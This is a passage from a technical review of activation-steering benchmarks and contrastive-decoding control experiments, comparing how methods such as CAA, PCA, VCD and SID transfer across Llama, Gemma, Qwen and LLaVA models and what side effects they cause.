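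Hossain and colleagues present the vector as a tool for analysis, not a remedy, and their other results support this. Mentioning a date in the prompt worked better than steering on every model. On held-out questions, steering changed between 15% and 22% of the answers that had no such conflict and should have stayed the same. The success rates also apply only if someone already knows which questions have the problem, and the team's detector for them did little better than chance. When the models wrote freely instead of rating two names, no intervention, including the date, consistently produced the newer name.

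## Benchmarks that run the same steering on several families

Most steering papers are hard to compare because each team picks its own models, behaviors, data and scoring. The choice of behavior alone can decide whether steering seems to work. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors and had another model score how strongly the answers expressed them, from 0 to 100. Steering toward personality traits averaged 90.8, slightly more than the 87.9 from prompting for them. Steering toward impersonations of public figures averaged only 51.4, compared with 89.1 from prompting. If one team steered Llama toward personality traits and another steered Qwen toward impersonations, the gap in their results would look like a difference between families even if the two models were equally steerable.

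In a benchmark, one team applies the same methods to the same behaviors across several models, using the same data and scoring. Like Da Silva and colleagues' replications, this is the lenient test of transfer, in which each model gets new vectors and settings.

### Five methods on Gemma, Llama and Qwen

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, ran five steering methods on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They steered each model to reduce two kinds of hallucination and two kinds of social bias. After each intervention, they tested behaviors they had not tried to change, such as reasoning, flattery, moral judgment and political views. The benchmark uses 18 datasets.

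The five methods are CAA, DIM, ACE, PCA and LAT. DIM and ACE use an average difference similar to CAA's for directional ablation, and ACE then adds back the average amount of that direction found in the negative examples. PCA adds the direction along which the activations vary most. LAT uses the main direction of variation in the differences between random pairs of activations, and adds its vectors at several layers.

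For each method and model, the team tried every second layer between a quarter and four-fifths of the way through the model. For methods that add a vector, they also tried whole-number strengths from −3 to 3. They discarded settings that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions, then kept the remaining setting that scored best on validation data.

Let $y_d$ be the model's score on dataset $d$ before steering and $y'_d$ its score afterwards, both between 0 and 1. If $T$ is the set of datasets for the behavior they steered, then

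$$\text{Effectiveness} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{d \in T}\frac{y'_d - y_d}{1 - y_d}.$$

This is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved. A rise from 0.60 to 0.70 counts as 0.25, because it covers a quarter of the distance to a perfect score. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 counts as 0.50.

For side effects, which the paper calls entanglement, they used the datasets for all the other behaviors, $O$:

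$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{d \in O}(y'_d - y_d)^2}.$$

Squaring stops opposite changes from canceling. If steering moves four other scores by +0.10, −0.10, 0 and 0, the plain average is zero but the entanglement is about 0.07. An unintended improvement raises entanglement as much as an equally large harmful change. Siu and colleagues therefore separated the two in a further analysis that left out political views, and found that harmful changes made up 84% of the squared total.

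### Hallucination results

The models differed most clearly when steered to avoid making up facts, which the team tested with questions drawn from Wikipedia. CAA and PCA raised Llama's accuracy by roughly 50%, while no method improved Gemma's or Qwen's much.

That 50% gain is relative to a very low starting point. On the validation questions, the steered Llama model got 11.5% right with CAA and 11.0% with PCA. This is about four more correct answers per hundred than without steering, which closes only about 4% of the gap to a perfect score by the effectiveness formula. With CAA, Gemma and Qwen scored 12.0% and 14.0% on the same questions, so steering brought Llama roughly level with Gemma but still behind Qwen.

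The search for settings was also noisy. With 200 validation questions and accuracy near 12%, the standard error is over two percentage points, more than most of the differences between settings. The selected settings add CAA's vector on Llama and Qwen but subtract it on Gemma. The difference in sign might reflect a real difference between the models, but it could easily be luck.

Steering worked better on the other kind of hallucination, in which a model contradicts a text in its prompt or answers a question the text does not settle. These results depended heavily on the filter that discards disruptive settings. Without it, the best validation score rose by 16 points on Llama, 11 on Gemma and 1 on Qwen.

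With PCA, the filter limited Llama to a strength of 1, and its score rose from 49.3% to 65.5% when the team allowed a strength of 3. Gemma and Qwen were already at the largest strength the search allowed, with or without the filter. Since the same strength can be a smaller relative push in one model than in another, Gemma and Qwen might have responded to PCA at higher, untested strengths.

To compare methods, Siu and colleagues divided effectiveness by entanglement. A higher ratio means more of the intended change for each unit of side effect, and a negative one means that the target behavior got worse. These are the ratios with the filter on:

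| Method | Hallucination: Gemma | Llama | Qwen | Bias: Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | −0.96 | 0.33 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 4.19 | 2.15 |
| CAA | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.24 | −0.41 | 4.26 | −0.05 |
| DIM | −0.66 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 5.22 | 5.61 | 6.88 |
| LAT | −0.31 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 7.05 | 1.42 | 8.37 |
| PCA | −0.79 | 1.76 | 0.58 | 1.77 | 2.13 | 5.31 |

All five methods reduced hallucination at least slightly on Llama and Qwen, but four of them increased it on Gemma. ACE had the best ratio of benefit to side effects on Qwen and the worst on Gemma. For bias, LAT was the best choice on Gemma and Qwen and the worst on Llama, while DIM did fairly well on all three. However, some ratios are high only because the side effects were tiny, and even the successful bias interventions closed less than 20% of the gap to a perfect score.

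### Side effects in opposite directions

On all three models, the side effects of steering were small for multiple-choice reasoning, where entanglement stayed below 2%. They were largest for social behaviors (such as flattery and favoring the developer's own products) and for moral and political judgments, at more than 10% on Llama and about 5% on the other two.

The political results for one model were a poor guide to those for another. The team gave the models pairs of left- and right-leaning opinions and measured how often they agreed with the left-leaning one. Steering against hallucination made Gemma more left-leaning and Llama more right-leaning, each compared with its own unsteered answers. These shifts were largest without the filter. Across the benchmark, hallucination steering produced shifts of up to 28% to the left and 25% to the right. Both models hallucinated less, so a developer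 who measured only hallucination would have missed the political shifts.

The political shifts might be less visible in the models' actual answers. When told to reply with the letter of one of two opinions, Llama gave something else 67% of the time and Gemma 35%, while Qwen almost always gave a letter. The team therefore compared the probabilities of the two letters. This shows which way a model leans even when it would have picked neither.

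Steering toward better moral judgment also had uneven results. It hardly helped Qwen, helped Gemma moderately, and improved Llama's score by up to 21%. On Llama, two of the methods that raised the moral score also unexpectedly increased social bias. Removing refusals damaged moral judgment badly on Llama but hardly at all on Qwen.

Even on a single model, the side effects depended on the steering method. PCA and CAA both reduced made-up facts on Llama, but PCA also made the model more faithful to texts in its prompt, while CAA made it less faithful. Steering only when the prompt resembled the target cases reduced side effects in most settings but did not eliminate them.

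### Steering within a limit on lost ability

Siu and colleagues chose their settings first and measured most of the damage afterwards. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) instead limited how much damage a setting could do when choosing it. Raj applied CAA to four chat models of similar size: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen2.5 7B. Raj tested the same seven behaviors as Panickssery and colleagues, including sycophancy, corrigibility and a preference for short-term rewards.

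Raj first computed a vector for each model and behavior at every layer and chose the layer where steering moved the behavior most on validation questions. With the layer fixed, Raj then tried strengths from −2 to 2 and measured how each one changed accuracy on three general benchmarks: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense). A strength $\alpha$ was acceptable only if

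$$\min_k \ \mathrm{LCB}_{95}\big[\Delta A_k(\alpha)\big] \ \ge\ -\varepsilon,$$

where $\Delta A_k$ is the change in accuracy on benchmark $k$, $\mathrm{LCB}_{95}$ is the lower end of its 95% confidence interval, and $\varepsilon$ is the budget for lost ability: 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Among the acceptable strengths, Raj picked the one with the largest effect on the behavior. Zero was always an option, so the procedure could choose not to steer.

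Raj then tested the settings on new questions without changing them. A setting passed if the behavior still changed in the intended direction and the scores on all three benchmarks stayed within the budget, again judged by the confidence intervals. Four models, seven behaviors and two steering directions make 56 cases.

| Budget | Cases with any steering | Survived on new questions | Share of steered cases | Share of all 56 |
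|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 steered cases still changed the behavior on new questions, but only 9 stayed within the limit on lost ability. The average gain in the probability of the target answer was nearly the same on the validation questions (0.125) and the new ones (0.124).

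Whether a setting passes the strictest budget depends partly on sample size. Suppose steering changes 64 of 1,500 answers, making 32 right and 32 wrong. Accuracy stays the same, but the 95% confidence interval reaches about one point below zero, so the setting fails. Raj acknowledges that some failures at 1 point may come from this uncertainty rather than from real damage.

### How the four models differed

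At the 1-point budget, 4 of Mistral's 5 steered cases survived and none of Llama 2's 3 did, but these counts are too small to show that Mistral is more robust. At the next budget, 3 points, Mistral had the lowest survival rate, with 8 of 14 cases, and Qwen had the highest, with 12 of 14.

Other results vary just as much:

| Model | Layers chosen | Average gain in probability | Beat vectors from shuffled labels | Sycophancy steering worked on a new topic |
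|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 11–13 of 32 | 0.168 | 96% | 1 of 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12–16 of 32 | 0.088 | 53% | 4 of 4 |
| Mistral 7B | 13–15 of 32 | 0.163 | 70% | 1 of 4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17–19 of 28 | 0.081 | 79% | 3 of 4 |

The best layers were about two-thirds of the way up in Qwen and between a third and a half of the way up in the other three. A developer who copied the layer number, or even the relative depth, from Llama to Qwen would have missed Qwen's best layers.

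The shuffled-label column comes from a control in which Raj randomly swapped the "shows the behavior" and "does not" labels before computing the vector, so the examples and procedure stayed the same but the labels no longer tracked the behavior. Raj made 20 such vectors for each steered setting and checked whether the real vector had a larger effect than nearly all of them. It did in nearly every setting on Llama 2 but in only about half on Llama 3.1, although its average effect on Llama 3.1 (0.088) was still far above the average for shuffled vectors (0.003). Vectors of the same length in random directions also had almost no effect on average in any of the four models, so length alone does not explain the effects.

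For the last column, Raj computed sycophancy vectors from questions about language-technology research and tested them on political questions, and vice versa. Transfer failed most sharply in Llama 2, where steering against sycophancy lowered the sycophantic answer's probability by 0.132 on research questions but by only 0.008 on political ones. Mistral's vectors had little effect even on their own topic, so there was little effect to transfer. The two models with the larger average gains did worse on a new topic, so a model's response on the original test is a poor guide to how far the steering will generalize, though four conditions per model are too few to establish this as a rule.

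The limit on lost ability also did not protect abilities it didn't cover. With the limit set at 3 points, accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell by 10 points on average. Raj used only 64 problems, so just 14 of the 56 individual results are clear losses, but the average drop is well over the limit. Siu and colleagues had found almost no effect on reasoning, but their filter kept the steering mild and their main reasoning tests required only a single letter as the answer. GSM8K requires a worked solution, in which one disturbed step can spoil the answer.

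In free-form writing, the four models' average sycophancy score moved as intended, from 1.35 with steering against it to 2.77 with steering toward it, on a scale of 0 to 4. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whichever way Raj steered. The models also differed in a way that multiple-choice tests would have missed, because only Llama 3.1 gave some answers that were still unfinished at the 4,096-token limit.

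### Mapping side effects between 67 behaviors

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering one behavior changes many others, and asked whether a developer could predict the changes. It covered 67 behaviors, from empathy to cautious handling of numbers, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

They computed a vector for each of 67 behaviors and kept those that reliably changed their target behavior, which left 52 in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. They then steered with each vector at five strengths on 96 prompts, generating four answers per prompt at each strength. A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviors, nearly all of them on a scale of 1 to 4. The slope of a behavior's score against steering strength measures how much that behavior changed. This took about 128,000 answers per model.

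Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect. Steering one behavior typically changed 22 others on Gemma-3-4B, 32 on Gemma-3-12B and 33 on Qwen. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, over the full range of steering strengths that kept the text fluent. In a small control on Gemma-3-4B, random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points.

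The sizes are comparable only within a model, because the range of steering strengths that kept output fluent differed so much between models. Qwen tolerated pushes roughly ten times as large, relative to its residual stream, as the Gemma models did. The scores also depend on the judge. A second judge from the Qwen family ranked answers very similarly, but a human rater's ranking met the team's standard for agreement on only 4 of 15 behaviors.

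All three models shared one dominant pattern, which accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects. It ranges from taking initiative, giving examples and building explanations step by step to giving short, punchy answers. A vector that makes a model volunteer suggestions is therefore likely to make it explain more, in either family. The pattern remained after the team adjusted the scores for answer length. It was far weaker in unsteered answers, where the leading pattern explained only about 10% of the variation. This suggests that steering creates much of the link between these behaviors, and that the link is not only due to overlap in their definitions.

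Safety behaviors follow this shared pattern more strongly in Qwen than in the two Gemma models. When the team ranked behaviors by how strongly they follow it, strictness in refusing requests was at the 27th and 48th percentiles in the Gemma models and at the 79th in Qwen. For four core safety behaviors combined, the pattern accounted for 41% and 43% of the side effects in the Gemma models and 60% in Qwen. A vector that targets only how much the model elaborates is therefore more likely to also change safety behaviors in Qwen. In the Gemma models, more of the side effects on safety fall outside the pattern, so a check on elaboration would miss them.

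### Predicting side effects without steering

Steering toward one behavior often affects a second behavior differently from how steering toward the second affects the first. On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where both effects were significant, 18 to 26% had opposite signs like this. Developers sometimes judge the risk of side effects by the angle between two steering vectors, assuming that similar directions have similar effects, but the angle can't show this asymmetry because it is the same whichever behavior is steered.

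Ong and colleagues built a forecast that does not have this symmetry, using only unsteered text. For each behavior $j$, they fitted a linear probe $r_j$, a list of weights that predicts the judge's score from the residual stream at a later layer. They also fitted a matrix $W$ that predicts the residual stream at that later layer from its value at the layer where they steer. The forecast effect of steering vector $v_i$ on behavior $j$ is then

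$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j.$$

A positive result predicts more of the behavior, and a negative result predicts less. Suppose the vectors have only two entries, with $v_i = (1, 0)$ and $r_j = (0.5, -2)$. Their dot product is 0.5, which predicts an increase. But if the layers in between turn $v_i$ into $(2, 1)$, the result is $2 \times 0.5 - 1 \times 2 = -1$, which predicts a decrease.

The forecast got the direction right for 68% of the effects on Gemma-3-4B, 78% on Gemma-3-12B and 71% on Qwen, counting only the tenth of effects that it predicted to be largest. Always guessing the more common direction was right 50 to 58% of the time. The plain angle between vectors did nearly as well as the forecast, at 66%, 75% and 67%, and the difference was not statistically clear on any model. The forecast clearly beat the plain angle in five of six comparisons at ranking all of a vector's side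 effects from most positive to most negative.

Correcting the angle for the directions in which activations naturally vary predicted side effects better on the Gemma models, while the uncorrected angle did better on Qwen. Even the best version for each model explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. The same forecasting method worked to a similar degree in both families, but the team had to refit the probes and the matrix for each model.

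### Differences within a family

Models from one family can differ as much as models from different families, so these results may not hold for Llama, Gemma or Qwen in general. Siu and colleagues repeated their tests on Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Some results held across sizes. LAT, for example, had the best ratio for bias on all three Qwen models. But DIM's ratio for bias was −2.75 on the 1.5B model, 0.54 on the 3B model and 6.88 on the 7B model, while across Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B it stayed between 5.22 and 6.88. Dividing by a small number makes such ratios unstable, but there is no sign in them that family matters more than size.

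The other two benchmarks also found that models in the same family respond differently to steering. In Raj's results, steering moved Llama 2 about twice as much as Llama 3.1, with Llama 2 closer to Mistral and Llama 3.1 closer to Qwen. In Ong and colleagues' results, 33% of the pairs had side effects on Gemma-3-4B and 49% on Gemma-3-12B, nearly the same as Qwen's 50%. They could steer a tendency to verify work on Gemma-3-4B and Qwen, but found no usable steering strength for it on Gemma-3-12B.

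When a benchmark tests only one or two models per family, a quirk of a single release looks the same as a family trait. The models also differ in many ways at once. Gemma-2-2B is about a quarter of the size of Llama-3.1-8B, so its poor hallucination results could come from its size, design, training or the range of steering strengths searched. Raj chose models of similar size, so size is an unlikely explanation for the differences between them, but they still have different tokenizers, attention layer designs and post-training.

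Siu and colleagues call their analysis descriptive for this reason. They suggest that side effects may arise because a model represents more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions, so that the concepts' directions overlap, and that these overlaps differ between models. Testing this would require finding the overlapping concepts behind a particular side effect and showing that the steering vector acts on them. The benchmark scores are consistent with this explanation and with several others.

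## Control experiments on contrastive decoding: answer bias and greedy decoding

A benchmark score can show that a method improved a model's answers, but not why. To find out why, researchers run a control experiment in which they replace the part of the method that is supposed to cause the improvement with something that cannot detect errors, such as random noise or a fixed number. If the gain remains, it is no evidence that the original part detects errors. Da Silva and colleagues ran this kind of control for DoLa by adding 20 to every logit, and steering experiments use random directions for the same purpose.

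The most thorough controls on contrastive decoding come from studies of models that take images as input, where it is used to stop the model from reporting objects that are not in the picture. Three methods appear in most of these studies, each meant to make the amateur hallucinate more than the expert. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), introduced by Leng and colleagues, adds noise to the amateur's image. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) gives the amateur a misleading instruction, for example that it is a confused object detector. Self-introspective decoding (SID) leaves the amateur only the parts of the image that the model attends to least.

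### A push toward "Yes"

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) tested these methods on LLaVA-v1.5 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and Qwen-VL-Chat (7 billion). Its main benchmark was POPE, a set of questions like "Is there a chair in the image?" for which the right answer is "Yes" exactly half the time. When the object is absent, it is random, popular, or "adversarial", meaning that it often appears alongside the objects in the picture.

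On LLaVA-v1.5-7B with greedy decoding, VCD helped on one set of questions and hurt on another. The questions use images from COCO and GQA, and all figures are percentages.

| Questions | Method | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | "Yes" when present | "Yes" when absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | none | 87.1 | 39.2 | 76.3 | 2.1 |
| COCO, random | VCD | 88.6 | 46.4 | 85.0 | 7.8 |
| GQA, adversarial | none | 80.9 | 54.0 | 84.9 | 23.1 |
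| GQA, adversarial | VCD | 78.0 | 63.3 | 91.3 | 35.3 |

The last two columns can be calculated from the other two. Because half the objects are present, the rate of "Yes" answers for present objects is accuracy plus the overall "Yes" rate minus 50 points. The rate for absent objects is 50 points plus the overall "Yes" rate minus accuracy.

VCD made the model answer "Yes" more often on both COCO and GQA. This raised accuracy on COCO, where the model had answered "Yes" too rarely, and lowered it on GQA, where it already answered "Yes" too often. But the rate of "Yes" answers about absent objects, the error VCD was designed to remove, rose on both datasets, and nearly quadrupled on COCO even though accuracy improved there.

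The push comes from the amateur, which is the model run on the noisy image. When Yin and colleagues scored that run by itself, it answered "Yes" to only 28.2% of the COCO questions and 41.3% of the GQA ones. The noise mostly made the model miss real objects rather than invent new ones. In one example, LLaVA-v1.5-7B hallucinated a count of four uncut fruits in a clean image, then counted three, two and none as the noise increased. VCD left the original answer of four unchanged.

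Subtracting a run that leans toward "No" pushes the answer toward "Yes". Suppose the expert's logit for "Yes" is 0.4 below its logit for "No", a margin of −0.4, and the amateur's margin is −1.2. At a contrast strength of $\beta = 1$, the new margin is

$$-0.4 + 1 \times \big(-0.4 - (-1.2)\big) = +0.4,$$

so the answer changes from "No" to "Yes". That is a correction if the object is present and a new hallucination if it is absent. The calculation is the same either way.

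Yin and colleagues then built two fake remedies that push the model toward "Yes" without contrastive decoding. One adds an instruction to answer "Yes" if possible. The other changes the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are close. On the random COCO questions, the second method raised accuracy from 87.1% to 89.6% on LLaVA-v1.5-7B (VCD reached 88.6%), from 86.7% to 90.0% on the 13B version (VCD reached 89.2%), and from 85.9% to 88.2% on Qwen-VL-Chat (VCD reached 87.7%). Like VCD, it failed on the adversarial GQA questions, where it lowered the 7B model's accuracy to 76.4%.

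### How one push could give opposite results in two models

Answer bias offers a simple explanation of why contrastive decoding transfers badly. For example, two models might separate present from absent objects equally well, with model B's margins all 1.0 higher than model A's. Every margin then rises by 0.8.

| Model | Margins, object present | Margins, object absent | Correct before | Correct after |
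|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.6, −0.2, 1.5, 2.0 | −3.0, −2.4, −1.6, −0.5 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| B | 0.4, 0.8, 2.5, 3.0 | −2.0, −1.4, −0.6, 0.5 | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The push changes only the answers whose scores were just below zero. In model A, two of those three answers are to questions about objects that are present, so the model gains more correct answers than it loses. In model B, the only such answer is to a question about an absent object, so the model loses a correct answer and gains none.

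This is more an inference from the arithmetic than a finding. The opposite results on COCO and GQA come from the same model. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) also reports a built-in bias in how often models answer "Yes", especially on GQA and one other dataset, so the starting bias depends on the questions as well as the model.

Yin and colleagues' results do include one case where the questions stay the same and the models disagree, the adversarial COCO questions:

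| Model | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | Change in "Yes" when present | Change in "Yes" when absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 83.6 → 81.9 | 42.6 → 53.1 | +8.8 | +12.2 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 84.3 → 83.8 | 41.0 → 49.7 | +8.2 | +9.2 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 84.0 → 84.5 | 39.7 → 43.7 | +4.5 | +3.5 |

Qwen-VL-Chat initially said "Yes" least often and was the only model to gain accuracy, as the explanation predicts. But its push was also less than half as large, so the starting bias can't fully explain the gain. The gain was also small, since half a point is only about 15 of 3,000 questions. The 13B model lost accuracy even though its "Yes" rate ended almost exactly at 50%, so Yin and colleagues' claim that accuracy rises as the answers approach an even balance is only roughly right. The result depends on whether the answers that change are mostly about present objects or absent ones.

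### How the plausibility constraint imitates greedy decoding

A second problem is that many papers on these methods compare contrastive decoding with ordinary sampling. Yin and colleagues give the example of LLaVA-v1.5-7B answering a question about a cell phone that is not in the picture. The model assigns 8.8% probability to "Yes" and 91.2% to "No", so greedy decoding always answers "No", while sampling answers "Yes" about one time in eleven.

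At its usual setting, the plausibility constraint in contrastive decoding removes any answer less than a tenth as probable as the most likely one. Here "No" has a probability of 91.2%, so the cutoff is 9.12% and "Yes" falls below it. The model therefore always answers "No", as it does under greedy decoding, and the contrast has no effect. If "Yes" had a probability of 20% and "No" 80%, both would pass the cutoff, so the constraint turns sampling into greedy decoding only when the model is already fairly sure.

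To measure this, Yin and colleagues ran sampling with the constraint but no contrast. These are accuracies in percent for LLaVA-v1.5-7B:

| Questions | Sampling | Sampling with constraint | VCD with sampling | Greedy, no contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | 83.6 | 85.4 | 87.8 | 87.1 |
| COCO, adversarial | 80.2 | 81.8 | 81.1 | 83.6 |
| GQA, random | 83.8 | 85.4 | 86.6 | 89.4 |
| GQA, adversarial | 75.1 | 76.3 | 76.4 | 80.9 |

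VCD beats sampling in every row but beats greedy decoding in only one. Yin and colleagues attribute nearly all of VCD's gain over sampling to the constraint. That fits the last row, but the constraint explains less than half of the gain on the random COCO questions. The push toward "Yes" probably explains much of the rest, since the model says "Yes" too rarely on those questions.

The choice of baseline can also make a method appear not to transfer. On the random COCO questions, sampling scores 3.5 points lower than greedy decoding with LLaVA-v1.5-7B, but only 0.8 points lower with Qwen-VL. Measured against sampling, a method that only recovered this loss would appear to help LLaVA but barely help Qwen-VL.

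When Yin and colleagues used greedy decoding both with and without contrastive decoding, the contrastive methods made image descriptions worse. They scored the descriptions with CHAIR, which checks the objects a caption mentions against a list of what the image contains. The share of captions with at least one hallucinated object rose from 21.6% to 25.4% with VCD and to 24.9% with SID.

### Whether the contrast can recognize a hallucination

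Even if a fake remedy matches a method's gain, the method may still be able to detect errors. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested for this ability directly in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. They asked LLaVA-v1.5-7B 9,000 POPE questions on COCO images and collected its "Yes" answers. About 260 of these were hallucinations and 3,453 were correct. A method that detects hallucinations should reduce the model's preference for "Yes" more on the hallucinated answers than on the correct ones.

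The score for this selectivity is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination is pushed away from "Yes" more strongly than a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 means no selectivity.

| Method | Selectivity | Average push on hallucinations | Average push on correct answers | Hallucinations pushed toward "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.52 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| ICD | 0.64 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
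| SID | 0.69 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

VCD's score is statistically indistinguishable from chance. ICD and SID do better than chance, but ICD's push is tiny compared with the model's typical margin of 3.16, and SID pushes most hallucinations in the wrong direction. An artificial push, built from a probe that detects object presence from the model's internal values, scored about 0.89, which shows that the test was sensitive enough.

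That probe also suggests why the contrast is so unselective. Information about whether an object is present was available from layer 8 of the expert, but most of it was also in the amateur, and subtracting one run from the other removes what they share.

Bendre and colleagues then replaced the contrast with a fixed number added to the "Yes" margin on every question. The best number, +0.84, gave an accuracy of 86.9%, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding, 85.9% for SID, and 85.0% for both VCD and ICD. They chose this number on the same questions, so its accuracy is slightly overstated. But replacing VCD's pushes with their average, which required no tuning, raised its accuracy from 85.0% to 86.5%, so the question-by-question variation in VCD's push lowers accuracy overall on this benchmark. The same replacement raised SID's accuracy by half a point and lowered ICD's by a tenth of a point.

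These tests cover one model and one benchmark. For captions, Bendre and colleagues used three models: LLaVA-v1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. This is the share of 500 captions with at least one hallucinated object, in percent:

| Decoding | LLaVA-v1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Constraint alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
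| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding is best on all three models, but the comparison is a little unfair because VCD and SID ran with sampling. A fairer baseline is the constraint alone, which also samples and uses the same cutoff. VCD scored four to five points below that baseline on all three models. SID scored slightly above it on LLaVA and clearly below it on the other two. Compared only with plain sampling, SID would have looked like a useful method for LLaVA that barely transferred.

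However, the constraint doesn't make long texts identical to greedy ones. On a separate set of image questions, the vocabulary overlap between LLaVA's constrained and greedy answers was 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly more than the 0.34 without the constraint. A cutoff of one tenth still allows many different word choices in a long text. The constraint more likely helps by excluding improbable words, some of which name objects that aren't in the image.

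For the noise control, Bendre and colleagues replaced the contrast on LLaVA with random numbers of the same average and spread and kept the constraint. Hallucinations appeared in 51.4% of captions when noise replaced VCD's contrast, compared with 57.2% for VCD itself. For SID, the rates were 51.5% with noise and 51.8% with the contrast. With 500 captions, the standard error is about two points, so noise isn't necessarily better than SID, but it was no worse, which is enough for this control.

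The team's argument that contrast raises the logits of hallucinated objects more often than it lowers them is weaker, because only the differences between logits matter. The relevant test is whether the logits of real objects rise more. Among the ten leading candidates at each step, SID raised the logits of real objects relative to those of hallucinated ones on all three models. On LLaVA, the average changes were +0.51 for real objects and −0.19 for hallucinated ones. VCD showed no such difference on any model. SID's contrast therefore seems to contain some information about what is in the image, even though it didn't produce better captions than noise.

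### Replies from defenders of contrastive decoding

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, accept that answer bias and the constraint distort the usual benchmarks, and designed a test without either. They showed LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP (7 and 13 billion parameters each) 2,000 images with five options labeled A to E, one of them an object in the picture and four of them absent. They rotated the options through all five positions, so a fixed preference for one letter would cancel, and left out the constraint. Their main measure is how much more the contrast raises the present object than the absent ones on average:

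$$\mathrm{CGM} = \Delta_{\text{present}} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{h} \Delta_h, \qquad \Delta = s_e - s_a,$$

where $s_e$ and $s_a$ are the expert's and amateur's logits for an option, and $h$ runs over the four absent objects. CGM stands for contrastive grounding margin.

For VCD on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average was −0.03, and the contrast favored the present object on only 42% of questions, which is consistent with the critics' view. The average was +0.39 for ICD, +1.28 for SID, and +3.25 for AvisC, a method whose amateur keeps only the image parts that draw unusually high attention. Accuracy rose from 71.1% to 77.5% with ICD, 81.5% with SID, and 83.1% with AvisC, but fell to 69.2% with VCD. Tripling the contrast strength improved ICD and AvisC further but hurt SID and VCD. At the original strength, SID had corrected 288 answers but spoiled 81, and a stronger contrast probably increases both effects.

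This is good evidence that the contrast in some methods carries information about the image. It is weaker evidence that those methods are useful, because the accuracies all come from sampling. Suppose the amateur gives every option the same score. At $\beta = 1$, the contrast then doubles the differences between the expert's logits. With two options, this raises the probability of the right one from 70% to about 84%. Sampling becomes more accurate, but the ranking stays the same, and greedy decoding would have picked the right option without the contrast.

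The same concern applies to Chen and colleagues' POPE results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. AvisC raised the rate of "Yes" answers from 74.4% to 76.0% for present objects and lowered it from 8.1% to 7.0% for absent ones. Greedy decoding can produce both changes, which a plain bias toward "Yes" cannot. Yin and colleagues' figures for greedy decoding on the same model work out to 76.2% and 5.2%. AvisC's lead in the multiple-choice test also did not extend to the image descriptions in the AMBER benchmark, where 48.0% of LLaVA's responses contained hallucinations with AvisC, compared with 46.4% without it and 39.0% with SID.

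*CONCOR* also provides the clearest evidence that answer bias doesn't fully explain poor transfer. Its single-answer test has no "Yes" option for ICD to favor, yet ICD raised accuracy on LLaVA-1.5-7B by more than six points and lowered it on InstructBLIP from 47.2% to 41.7% (7B) and from 21.8% to 12.8% (13B). On InstructBLIP, the contrast favored wrong answers on average, with a mean CGM of −0.06 (7B) and −0.37 (13B). One likely reason is that ICD was applied differently to the two model families. The misleading instruction replaced the language model's system prompt on LLaVA, but on InstructBLIP it went only to the small network that extracts image features, leaving the language model's prompt unchanged. ICD helped the larger InstructBLIP slightly when the options included two to four present objects, so even this result depends on the question format.

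Another reply is that contrastive decoding works but should be used selectively. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HALMES*, concede that applying it at every step spoils correct text. They trained a small detector to identify when a hallucination is likely from the model's attention patterns, and applied contrastive decoding only then. On Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, this reduced hallucinated objects in COCO captions for all five contrastive methods tested.

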